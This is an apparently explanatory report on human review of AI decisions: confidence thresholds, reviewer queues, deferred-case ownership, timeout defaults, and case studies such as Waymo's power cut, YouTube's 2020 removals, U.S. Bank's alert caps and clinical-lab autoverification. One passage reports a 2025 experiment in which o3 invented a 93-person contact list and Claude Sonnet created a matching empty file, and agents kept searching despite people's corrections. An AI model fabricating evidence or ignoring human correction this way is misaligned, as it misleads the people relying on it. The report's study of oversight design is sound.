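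A version that used the plain average instead of v did far worse. If the model got its first few questions at some level right, this version stopped deferring questions at that level, so it received no more reviews that could correct its mistake. One setting used a small Qwen model and a set of mathematics problems. Over 100 runs with different random draws, this version's extra cost compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a wrong answer costs 1. Runs that deferred less had higher costs.

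The researchers tested how much it helps to take the queue into account on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The penalty for a review was a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer, and each question in the queue added 0.03 for every round it waited. One question arrived per round, and the queue could hold eight. The table compares KL-PBD+, a more aggressive version of the algorithm, with a similar algorithm that ignores the queue. The figures are extra penalties over 50,000 questions, in the same unit as before.

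| Chance that experts clear a question in a round | Extra cost, watching the queue | Extra cost, ignoring the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

When experts cleared every question immediately, the two algorithms did equally well. When experts were slow, ignoring the queue led to much worse results. At the slowest rate, the difference was equivalent to about one more wrong answer for every six questions. Part of that was the penalty for waiting, but a full queue also forces the system to release the next answer without review, however doubtful it is. Algorithms that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds at that rate, so whether an expert saw a question often depended on when it arrived. Any organisation that keeps a fixed threshold and lets the queue overflow will also leave cases unreviewed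 largely because of when they arrive.

Taking the queue into account made less difference on a set of school mathematics problems, where the same Qwen model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed help. Over 100,000 of those problems, the extra cost was 35 with queue awareness and 71 without it.

Slow experts also made the system less accurate, even with the best algorithm. In a test on artificial data, when experts cleared every question immediately, the average threshold was 0.875 and the system was 99.4% accurate. When experts cleared a question in only a fifth of rounds, the average threshold fell to 0.27 and accuracy to 77.1%. Lowering the threshold limits the damage from a shortage of reviewers, but many errors that reviewers would have caught still get through.

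These simulations use an answer key in place of the expert and draw every question from the same fixed set, so the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. In a real surge it may well change, because whatever is filling the queue may also be making the model less accurate. A system relying on last month's reviews would then overestimate the model's reliability and release too many decisions without review.

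### When no threshold is enough

Wang and Rachev build such changes into their model, in which the AI switches at random between a normal state and one or more states where its errors on the same tasks do more harm. In those states, the greater harm is a reason to raise the confidence threshold, but people will also soon be busier, which is a reason to lower it. They prove that the threshold should rise if the first effect is larger. They assume that it is, and say this is typical where errors do far more harm than delay, as in fraud detection or health care.

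They also identify a limit beyond which changing the threshold can't help. Suppose an organisation has decided, for reasons of safety, that people must see certain cases. The number of such cases varies with the state of the AI, so the organisation takes a long-run average:

required reviews per hour = sum over states of (share of time in the state × required reviews per hour in that state)

If cases arrive faster on average than all the reviewers together can clear them, every policy either lets the queue grow without end or releases some cases without the human review they were supposed to get. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, take on fewer cases or improve the model.

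Suppose people in the office must review 50 applications an hour on four days out of five and 120 an hour on the fifth, when a new form makes the model unreliable. The average is 64 an hour, below the 72 that six reviewers can clear. If the fifth day required 170 an hour, the average would be 74, and no threshold could satisfy the safety rule without the backlog growing from week to week.

An office can stay within the limit and still fall days behind. At 120 an hour, the backlog grows by 48 an hour and reaches 480 by the end of the day. On the following days, the office can clear only 22 of the backlog an hour, so it needs more than two working days to catch up. The queue is mathematically stable, but an office that promised same-day answers would break that promise to hundreds of applicants every week.

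The limit follows from the rates at which tasks enter and leave a queue, so it doesn't depend on Wang and Rachev's simulation, which has several problems. In the simulation, ten tasks arrive each minute, and five reviewers handle 1.2 tasks a minute each. Their total capacity should therefore be 6 a minute, but the paper gives it as 7.5. The system is overloaded at either figure, as intended, but it is unclear which one the simulation used.

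The headline result is a 55.4% lower cost than with a fixed threshold. Wang and Rachev explain that the fixed threshold builds up "massive queues", but their own table gives it an average queue of 0.22 tasks, compared with 6.14 for their best policy. If the table counts tasks the way their model does, including those under review, an average of 0.22 means that the fixed threshold sent people less than 3% of the tasks, when they could have handled about 60%. It also had a severe error rate of 40.85%. The fixed threshold seems to have left the reviewers idle, so the lower cost is weak evidence for the value of changing the threshold with the backlog.

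The table's more useful comparison is between a policy that followed the backlog but ignored the state of the AI, which cost 27.00, and the best policy, which followed both and cost 26.05. Knowing when the AI had become less reliable lowered the cost by about 3.5%, but it also cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. Saketos and colleagues provide much better evidence for watching the queue, since their two algorithms performed identically when there was no queue.

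### Robotaxis in a power cut

The usual waiting-time formulas assume that cases arrive independently, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco caused many robotaxis to ask for help at about the same time. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests piled up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

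Waymo published no staff numbers in that account. In February 2026 it told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when cars ask for help now and then for unrelated reasons. But if 300 cars asked at once and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait about four minutes even with all 70 assistants free, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

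A delay on the road also does more harm than a delay in an office, because a stopped car holds up everyone behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others in the jams that day. This makes the order in which people answer requests matter a great deal. Answering the car at the front may free five others, while answering one in the middle frees none. A system that treats every request as separate can't take this into account.

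Smith speculates that companies in the industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity, which could make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also raises other possible explanations, such as a wireless network failure. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog but did not say how it had ranked the requests.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. After this one, it began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". That information gives a car better grounds for confidence, so it needs to send fewer requests even if the threshold stays the same. This is better than lowering the threshold, as long as the added confidence is justified. Waymo also promised to improve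 its emergency procedures. Before the outage, Smith had argued for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube was short of reviewers because the pandemic kept many of them out of the office, not because uploads had jumped. The company announced that software would remove more videos without human review and warned that some removals would be mistakes. By its own figures, it removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months.

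| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | about a quarter | about half |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, so they had not become much more willing to complain. But appeals succeeded twice as often in the later period, which suggests that the removals had become less accurate. The figures don't show the actual error rate because they leave out wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

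YouTube chose this outcome knowingly. With few reviewers, it could leave doubtful videos up or take them down, and it took them down, especially where it feared harm to children or violent extremism. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the software decide more cases, but somebody still has to decide whether it should leave doubtful videos up or remove them. BACID would make that choice separately for each type of video, by comparing the expected harm of keeping a video with the expected loss from removing it.

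The company also reduced the harm its mistakes caused. When software removed a video without review, the company generally didn't issue a strike, which can lead to the loss of a channel, unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. These measures suited the policy because a lower threshold is justified when errors do less harm. An office under pressure could similarly let applicants reopen an automatic refusal within a month without applying again.

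### The bank that fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank was penalized for limiting the number of cases its staff had to review. American banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. U.S. Bank's software raised alerts for employees to investigate, but for several years, until 2014, the bank capped the number of alerts based on how many its employees could handle. In February 2018, federal prosecutors and regulators announced penalties totalling $613 million.

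The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious transactions because of the cap. Its employees regularly investigated samples of transactions from just below the cut-off. In late 2011 they found that, over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled transactions had led to a report to the government. The bank stopped the tests in 2012 instead of hiring more investigators and moving the cut-off. When it later went back over old transactions without the caps, it found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports.

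Prosecutors objected to the cap, although it resembles the policy that the three papers recommend. Investigators were scarce, each additional alert would have delayed the others, and the bank reserved its staff for the highest-ranked alerts. The cap might even have been justified under a model of the bank's own costs, because an unreported transaction costs the bank nothing on the day, and most of the harm falls on the victims of whatever crime produced the money. The bank could add the expected penalty to the error cost, but it would then be treating a legal duty as a price it may choose to pay.

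Cases covered by this duty are therefore ones that people must see, in Wang and Rachev's sense, and a backlog can't justify releasing them. If the law entitles certain applicants to a human decision, the office should keep their applications outside the moving threshold and staff for them first. It can then lower the threshold for the rest. If the protected cases alone exceed capacity, the office has a staffing problem that lowering the threshold would only hide.

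A cut-off can still be legitimate, since a bank can't investigate every transaction and American rules allow it to concentrate on the riskiest ones. U.S. Bank's mistake was to base the number of alerts on the number of staff. Besanson's advice to put one person in charge of both the rule and the staffing wouldn't have prevented this, because that person could also fit the rule to the budget.

A threshold that stays low for a long time is a warning sign. Lowering it for an afternoon can handle a surge, but keeping it low for years amounts to a permanent cut in review. Suppose the office's deferral rate settles at 8%, and the office copes by releasing 80 applications a day that it would otherwise defer, at about 85% confidence. The expected cost of errors is $15 per released application, compared with $3 if a reviewer decides, so the 80 releases lose $960 a day. A seventh reviewer would cost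 $480 a day. The office can only make this comparison if it records every decision it released because the queue was long, along with the threshold that would have applied on a quiet day.

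## Who owns a deferred case, and by when it must be decided

More reviewers or a lower threshold will shorten the office's queue, but neither helps a case that has dropped out of it. For example, a reviewer might open a deferred application, write to the applicant's employer about a missing figure, and go on leave. The software no longer lists the file as waiting, so no colleague picks it up, and nobody reads the employer's reply. The office must decide in advance who should notice such a case, how soon, and what happens to the applicant if nobody does.

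### Owners for the case, the queue and the model

The reviewer owned the case, so they had to decide it or hand it back. The queue owner remains answerable for cases that a reviewer has already opened, and should have noticed that this one had stalled. The model owner is responsible instead for keeping the model accurate and its confidence scores calibrated.

| | What the owner does | What happens without an owner |
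|---|---|---|
| Case | Decides it or hands it back | A file stays open for weeks while colleagues assume someone is working on it |
| Queue | Watches the age of every undecided case, reassigns stalled ones, asks for more staff | Reviewers do good work on the files they open, and nobody notices the others |
| Model | Checks accuracy and calibration, corrects errors that keep coming back | Reviewers fix the same mistake every day and the model goes on making it |

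These gaps are hard to see in ordinary statistics. The engineers can count the stalled application as a success because the system was right to refer a doubtful case to a person. The average waiting time omits it because that figure covers only decided cases. The queue owner therefore needs a list of open files sorted by age, and a reviewer's claim on a file should lapse after a day or so without work.

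In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend assigning accountability to roles before anything goes wrong. Otherwise an organisation has to work out afterwards which of many small steps caused the harm, and sometimes no single step did. They also warn against letting AI agents act through shared accounts. The warning applies to people too, because if all six of the office's reviewers log in under one name, the records can't show who left a file open.

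### How long a case can wait

The time limit for a case depends on how long the office can still change the outcome. Besanson calls this the *reversibility window*, the period before an action becomes harder to undo.

Suppose the office pays out a loan on the model's approval and has a reviewer check it afterwards. Recalling the payment takes 20 minutes and must be finished by 4 p.m. About 95% of reviews finish within 15 minutes, so a reviewer should open the file by 3:25. If the payment went out at 3:00, the file can wait 25 minutes in the queue. With six reviewers, about 0.4% of files wait longer than that when the office defers 6% of applications, but about 40% do when it defers 7%.

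For most of the office's deferred applications, though, nothing happens until a reviewer decides, so there is no action to undo. The time limit for a decision depends on when the delay would cause harm that a later approval can't repair. If a buyer needs a loan by noon on Friday to keep a house, an approval at one o'clock is too late.

Besanson uses the same term for how long a released action stays reversible and how long a held one can wait. In his purchase-order example, the order hasn't gone out while the manager decides, so the ten-minute limit can't be the time left to cancel it. The organisation chooses that figure after consulting its lawyers and the managers concerned. Anyone who borrows his method has to work out the two limits separately.

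Time limits also give reviewers an order of priority. Taking the case with the least time left works well until the queue is overloaded. Suppose one reviewer has three cases that take five minutes each, with 4, 9 and 30 minutes left. Working in order of urgency, the reviewer finishes the first after 5 minutes and the second after 10, so both are late. Skipping the first case would get the other two done on time. Whether the reviewer should skip it depends on its expiry default.

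### When nobody answers in time

Besanson's framework, SARC, always denies an action if the time limit for a person's decision expires. SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) describes software that surrounds an AI agent and checks what it does. Some constraints forbid an action, others penalize it, and escalation constraints require a person to decide. Besanson argues that "escalation without a bound is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy", so whoever writes an escalation constraint must also state the time limit.

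When an action triggers an escalation constraint, the software holds the action and sends it to a person. If the person approves, the action proceeds, and if they refuse, the agent looks for another plan. If the person changes the action, the software reruns all its checks on the new version, so a manager who raises the amount of an order can't accidentally get around a spending limit. In the published algorithm, a timeout ends the agent's whole run, so an unanswered request has harsher consequences than a refusal.

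The argument for denying unanswered actions is that approving them by default would remove oversight when the queue is longest. Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task, and no forbidden action got through when the checks were exact. That result follows almost directly from the design, since the software blocks whatever the checks catch. It is little evidence of how many useful orders real managers would lose by answering late.

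Denying a purchase order usually does little harm, because someone can resubmit it the next day. In other settings, doing nothing is dangerous. A robotaxi that stops to wait for an answer can block the street, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Doing nothing can also hurt someone who has applied for help.

Besanson lists refusals of essential services among the decisions that should go to a person. Suppose an agent proposes to refuse someone's unemployment benefit and nobody answers in time. SARC blocks the refusal, but the applicant still gets no money because nobody has approved the claim. If the agent had proposed approval and the software had sent that to a person, a timeout would have blocked the payment too. In both cases, the timeout has the same effect as a refusal for someone who needs the rent by Friday.

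An office can choose a better default by comparing the harm from each mistake. Let r be the chance that the applicant is entitled to what they asked for. Then:

cost of approving by default = (1 − r) × cost of a wrong approval

cost of refusing by default = r × cost of a wrong refusal

Say a borrower who has lost a job asks for a pause in repayments. Wrongly granting a month's pause costs the office $20, and wrongly refusing it costs the borrower $200 in fees and missed bills. If r is 0.6, approving by default costs $8 on average and refusing by default costs $120. Approval is the better default unless r is below about 0.09.

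The wrong approval is cheap here only because the pause lasts a month and the office can end it after a proper review. Automatic approval also gives people with false claims a reason to welcome a long queue, or even to lengthen it. Default approvals should therefore be small, temporary and recoverable. The office might end up with rules like these:

| Application | What sets the time limit | Time limit | Expiry default |
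|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | Promise of a same-day answer | End of the day | More waiting, with a new date for the applicant and an alert to the queue owner |
| Loan for a house purchase | Seller's deadline | Two hours before the deadline | More waiting, with a call so the buyer can ask the seller for more time |
| Loan already paid out, under review | Last chance to recall the payment | 3:25 p.m. | Recall the payment |
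| Pause in repayments after a job loss | Next repayment date | The day before | Approve for one month |

A person still has to review each case after its default takes effect. The office should also keep defaults out of the data it uses to retrain the model. If it recorded them as reviewers' decisions, the model would be trained on outcomes that depended on the length of the queue.

Reid and colleagues suggest acting before cases expire, by setting a maximum load per reviewer, per risk level and per period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation slows the AI agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. They give no figures, because the sustainable load depends on the work. The office's six reviewers already average ten files an hour each at 6% deferral. If the office set ten as the maximum, the team's capacity would equal the arrival rate, with no slack, and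 it would need a seventh reviewer.

To tell when reviewers are close to the limit, Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent per item, how often the system escalates and how often reviewers overrule it. They also recommend planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch. Reviewers can shorten the queue by signing files without reading them, so a short queue alone is weak evidence that they are keeping up.

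### What the reviewer receives and may change

A reviewer who has five minutes for a file can't spend three of them finding out why it was sent to them. A Microsoft design guide lists common faults when an AI system hands over to a person: the signal comes too late or is easy to miss, or the person doesn't know how to take over or what to do next.

The office's handover record should start with the decision the reviewer has to make and the deadline for making it. It should give the reason for the deferral, such as two payslips that disagree, and point to the entries concerned. It should also state what the system has already done. If the system has asked the applicant for a document, a second request wastes a day, and if it has sent money, the reviewer needs to know how long the office has to recall it. The record should end with the names of everyone who has handled the file and the default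 outcome if the deadline passes without a decision.

Each fact in the record also needs a source. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four AI agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed and searched for the contacts for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A note of who created the file, and from what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real contact list. The office's reviewers likewise need to know whether an income figure comes from a payslip or is the model's own estimate.

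Reviewers must be able to overrule the model on any case without asking the model owner, because a reviewer who can only click "approve" or leave the case waiting has little control. Where AI agents act by themselves, Reid and colleagues would also let reviewers stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, reverse its pending actions and switch to manual work.

Changing the threshold is a different power because it affects thousands of later applicants. The office could let the queue owner lower it for an afternoon, within limits agreed beforehand. A lasting change should need agreement from the model owner, the queue owner and someone accountable for harm to applicants. The third person matters because the other two could choose a threshold that suits the budget, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts.

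Besanson recommends keeping a history of every threshold that records its owner, approval, effective date and later changes. Lawyers, compliance staff, engineers and experts in the work would all sign off. He is concerned that a rule can go out of date unnoticed. Software can follow a threshold perfectly, and keep flawless records of doing so, after the legal interpretation behind it has changed.

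### Held results in the clinical laboratory

Hospital laboratories offer a working example of these arrangements. After an analyser measures a blood sample, software checks each result against a set of rules. It releases results that pass every rule to the doctor and holds the rest for a technologist or specialist. The software defers by fixed rules rather than by a confidence score, but the laboratory must make the same decisions about ownership, handover and delay.

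*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes such a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, which runs about 270,000 tests a month. The rules draw on international guidance, including *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019). The software holds a result if the analyser reports a fault, the value is outside set limits, or the value is dangerously high or low. It also compares related results. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so a direct value above the total must be an error. When the software holds a result, it shows the specialist which rule triggered the hold.

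Another rule, the delta check, compares a result with the same patient's previous one. The largest change that passes is

1.96 × √2 × √(analyser variation² + patient variation²)

Both variations are typical percentages, and the √2 is there because the old and new results both vary. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports variations of 7.1% and 21.2% for one thyroid hormone test at a Beijing hospital, which give a limit of about 62%. If a patient's last result was 2.0, a new result of 3.0 passes this rule, but the software holds a result of 3.3 for a person to check.

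The Turkish laboratory spent about six months validating its rules before the system was fully in use. It first tested simulated results at, above and below each limit. Then the software marked real results as fit or unfit for release while specialists kept checking them by hand. This showed that the limits for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, were too wide. The software would have approved some results that small disturbances in voltage or water quality had shifted. The laboratory narrowed the limits and switched on automatic release one test at a time.

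| Laboratory | Share released automatically | Median turnaround before | Median turnaround after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çanakkale, emergency tests | 65% | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Çanakkale, routine tests | 73.3% | 80 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Beijing, thyroid tests | 77.8% | 122.1 minutes | 88.6 minutes |

Release rates vary with the test and the patients. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* reports that software released between 85.7% and 98.5% of results on five blood-clotting tests. Some laboratories are now trying machine learning in place of fixed rules. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes one such system that passed 88.14% of reports in a blind test.

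The share of results released by software can overstate how much work the software saves. In Çanakkale, it released 71% of all results, but only 21% of tubes needed no human review. One tube is usually used for several tests, and a specialist has to step in if even one result is held. If each test independently had a 71% chance of passing, only about 21% of tubes with four or five tests would pass every test. An office that splits each application into several automatic checks would see the same gap.

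Punctuality also improved only modestly. The laboratory aims to finish emergency tests within 75 minutes, and the share that missed this target fell from 16.9% to 14.2%. Çinpolat compared one month before the change with one month after, so other differences between the months may have contributed.

Neither study shows how often the software released a wrong result. Çinpolat says the laboratory couldn't calculate this, because it didn't compare the software's decision with a specialist's for every sample. In a five-day trial by Gao and colleagues, technologists rechecked 151 of the samples that the software passed and found no errors. With so few checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, or about 850 of the 43,224 samples that passed in the next three months. Two of the Gao paper's ten authors work for the company that makes the analysers and the software.

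The laboratories do have clear answers about ownership. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises the laboratory manager to appoint a team, record each member's duties and approve every rule. The team monitors the system daily and rechecks it at least once a year and after any change to the rules or the analysers. Where the software releases results as soon as the analyser finishes, staff must be able to stop it at any time.

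Rimac and colleagues also want a written procedure for held results, with steps such as looking at earlier results, calling the ward or asking for a new sample. The software never releases a critical value, one that calls for urgent treatment. A person checks it and reports it to the doctor immediately. Any other held result stays held if nobody decides on it in time. That is safer in a hospital than in most offices, because the doctor who ordered the test is expecting an answer and can call the laboratory.

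A rule that holds too many results causes delay without making anyone safer. Technologists at a Beijing hospital examined 381 held samples and found that 9.4% had failed only because a limit was too strict, so the hospital widened those limits. The Mayo Clinic's core laboratory generally holds a result only where a technologist can add something, according to Titus.

### Waiting for a video call

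During the pandemic, many American states hired the company ID.me to check the identity of people who claimed unemployment benefits. An applicant uploaded an identity document and a selfie, and software compared the two faces. ID.me (2022) told Congress in a letter that 85% to 90% of users passed this check in minutes. The software sent the rest to a video call with an employee, and only an employee could reject an applicant.

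That is a sensible rule for deferral, but the calls didn't come in time. In April 2021 the average wait was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me did this work, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). In North Dakota it was nearly ten hours. The company had stopped booking appointments because they were "hindering efficiency", and it offered no callbacks. Anyone who relied on a shared phone or a library computer might have had to give up.

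The committee chairs also accused ID.me of understating its wait times to the IRS. Its chief executive denied their accusations, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The wait times come from ID.me's data.

ID.me was responsible for the calls, while the states were responsible for deciding on benefits and for most of the other ways to prove identity. ID.me says it never meant its online service to be the only route. An applicant who abandoned a nine-hour wait had not failed ID.me's check, and the state had not refused the claim, so neither organisation would have counted a wrong decision. In New Jersey, where people could also prove their identity in person through another company, the average wait was six minutes. The in-person option probably helped, although the figures don't isolate its effect.

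The states had good reason not to pay everyone stuck in the queue. The Labor Department's inspector general later identified $45.7 billion in potentially fraudulent unemployment claims. But blocking claims by default also hides mistakes. In August 2020, Georgia began telling about 78,000 people with blocked claims that they could verify their identities through ID.me. About 19,000 tried and more than 14,000 succeeded. The roughly 59,000 who didn't try may have been mostly fraudsters, but some may have been honest claimants who had given up or never saw the message.

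### Posts that stayed up during review

At Meta, the default for undecided cases favoured the people whose posts were awaiting review and harmed others. The company's cross-check programme gave posts by certain politicians, celebrities and business partners extra human review before removal, so they stayed up while they waited. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) that the programme could select more posts than its reviewers could handle, and that a decision took more than five days on average.

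Meanwhile the posts stayed up, although Meta's first check had found that they broke its rules. The programme was set up to prevent wrongful removals, and it did so partly by leaving harmful posts online. A post often gets most of its views in the first days, so much of the harm had happened by the time a reviewer removed one.

The Board told Meta to remove or hide seriously harmful posts during the extra review, which changes the expiry default for the cases where delay does the most damage. It also told Meta to stop running the programme with a backlog, but not to do this by selecting fewer posts. Otherwise, Meta could have cleared the backlog just by adjusting a threshold.

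### Eye images that the system would not read

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand abstained reasonably, but the handover was badly planned. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system checked the images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It graded them within minutes, whereas patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read them. It rejected poor-quality images to avoid giving wrong answers.

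For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics. It rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so their images were worse than the ones developers normally use to test such systems. Some nurses could see that a slightly blurred image showed a healthy eye, but they couldn't overrule the rejection.

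The protocol sent patients with unreadable images to an eye specialist, often at another hospital. Some had to make a long journey and lose a day's pay, although nobody had found anything wrong with their eyes. The software's error rate would not have included these referrals, because the system had given no answer.

The researchers later changed the protocol so that refused images went to a specialist, who reviewed each one with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. This did not require changing the model or its quality threshold.

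### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to trust such output too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case, which the Thai nurses could not do.

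Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. At the office, competence would include being able to judge a self-employed applicant's accounts, and training would cover the kinds of application on which the model does badly. Reviewers with authority can approve an application that the model would refuse. Support should include enough time and colleagues to do the work.

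These duties don't apply yet. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

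Neither article sets a time limit or a default outcome for cases not decided in time. An organisation could appoint competent, well-trained reviewers with full authority over every case and still have them get to many applicants too late. Besanson infers both a time limit and a default from the requirement of effective oversight, but acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about how to turn the Act's wording into operating rules. His example, purchasing, isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

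## How accurate reviewers are on the cases they are sent

Even a competent reviewer with enough time gets some cases wrong. The office has assumed its reviewers make mistakes on 3% of the applications they are sent. If that figure came from their record on ordinary applications, their error rate in the queue could be several times higher.

Releasing a deferred application without review would cost $20 on average, while a review costs $4. Reviewing these applications therefore stops saving money once reviewers get 16% of them wrong.

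| Reviewers' error rate on deferred cases | Reviewers' errors a day | Day's total cost | Saving compared with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | $13,600 | $7,800 |
| 10% | 60 | $17,800 | $3,600 |
| 16% | 96 | $21,400 | none |
| 20% | 120 | $23,800 | a loss of $2,400 |

At 16%, reviewers still prevent 24 errors a day, but this saves only $2,400, the same amount the office pays in wages. With seven reviewers on shift, a review costs $5.60 and the break-even rate falls to 14.4%.

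Near the threshold, a much lower reviewer error rate is enough to make review cost more than it saves. At 92% confidence, a $4 review is worthwhile only if reviewers get fewer than 4% of these applications wrong.

### Harder cases than usual

The cases a model defers because of low confidence are often hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. These cameras take huge numbers of pictures, about 70% of them with no animal. The system built to filter out the empty ones deferred about 1% of the images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

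Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of images from the same project. When the researchers showed deferred images to 198 paid participants, with no information about the model, they got 58.4% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The drop from 96.1% isn't a fair measure of how much harder the deferred images were, because the participants weren't the same people as the volunteers and the researchers had picked the test images so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

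A fairer comparison is still discouraging. Participants who couldn't see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. If those rates held for all the deferred images, people would be right on about 60%, hardly better than the model's 57.7%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the test images were otherwise typical, but it shows how little a reviewer can add when they struggle with the same images as the model.

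The office's reviewers have a better chance of improving on the model's decisions, because they can call an employer or ask for another payslip. If they see only what the model saw, their accuracy may fall along with the model's.

### What to tell a reviewer about the model

Bondi and colleagues tested how the wording of a handover affects the person who gets it. Participants first learned how to read the images and practised on ten examples, and the model was right on nine of them. Each participant then judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers didn't tell them that the model had deferred every image.

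| Message shown with the image | Share of images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Only that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| That the model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56.5% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper. Participants did better when they knew the model had deferred, possibly because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. The researchers didn't record how long participants took, so they couldn't check this explanation.

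Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate. On images the model got wrong, a prediction shown by itself lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, worse than guessing. On images the model got right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because people already agreed with most of the model's correct answers. People also followed the model more when they were unsure.

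The harm depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Given those two shifts, showing the prediction would help if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images. The office's model is right on 80% of its deferred applications, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its reviewers should see the proposed decision. The reviewers may also be more accurate than the participants, in which case correct suggestions would help them less.

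Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images also took the test. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the messages' effects combined differently for each.

In a newer study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the AI made several predictions about a case and withheld the ones it was unsure of. Withholding them partly offset the damage that wrong predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment than they did without any AI. They may have read a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, in which case the display should show "not assessed" instead of leaving a gap.

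The harm appeared only among clinicians who hadn't used AI before. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study can't show that experience made the difference. According to the paper, the clinicians may have needed more training with the tool. The study differs from the Serengeti experiment in that the clinicians saw part of the AI's output on the case they were reviewing.

In another design, the person judges the case before seeing any model output. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment, the prediction of how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Participants made an initial estimate, and software showed them the algorithm's risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. Their predictions were better than those of people who always saw the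 score. Even without the extra software, the office could have its reviewers see the reason for the deferral and record a decision before seeing what the model had proposed.

### Errors too rare to notice

People also miss things they seldom encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

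In this respect, the office's queue is better than universal approval. One in five proposals in the queue is wrong, so reviewers regularly find mistakes. If they had to approve all 10,000 applications, about one in 47 would be wrong, and after long runs of correct proposals they would come to expect the next to be correct too. Errors are even harder to catch in the daily audit, where only one in a hundred answers is wrong, which is another reason for auditors to decide without seeing the model's answer.

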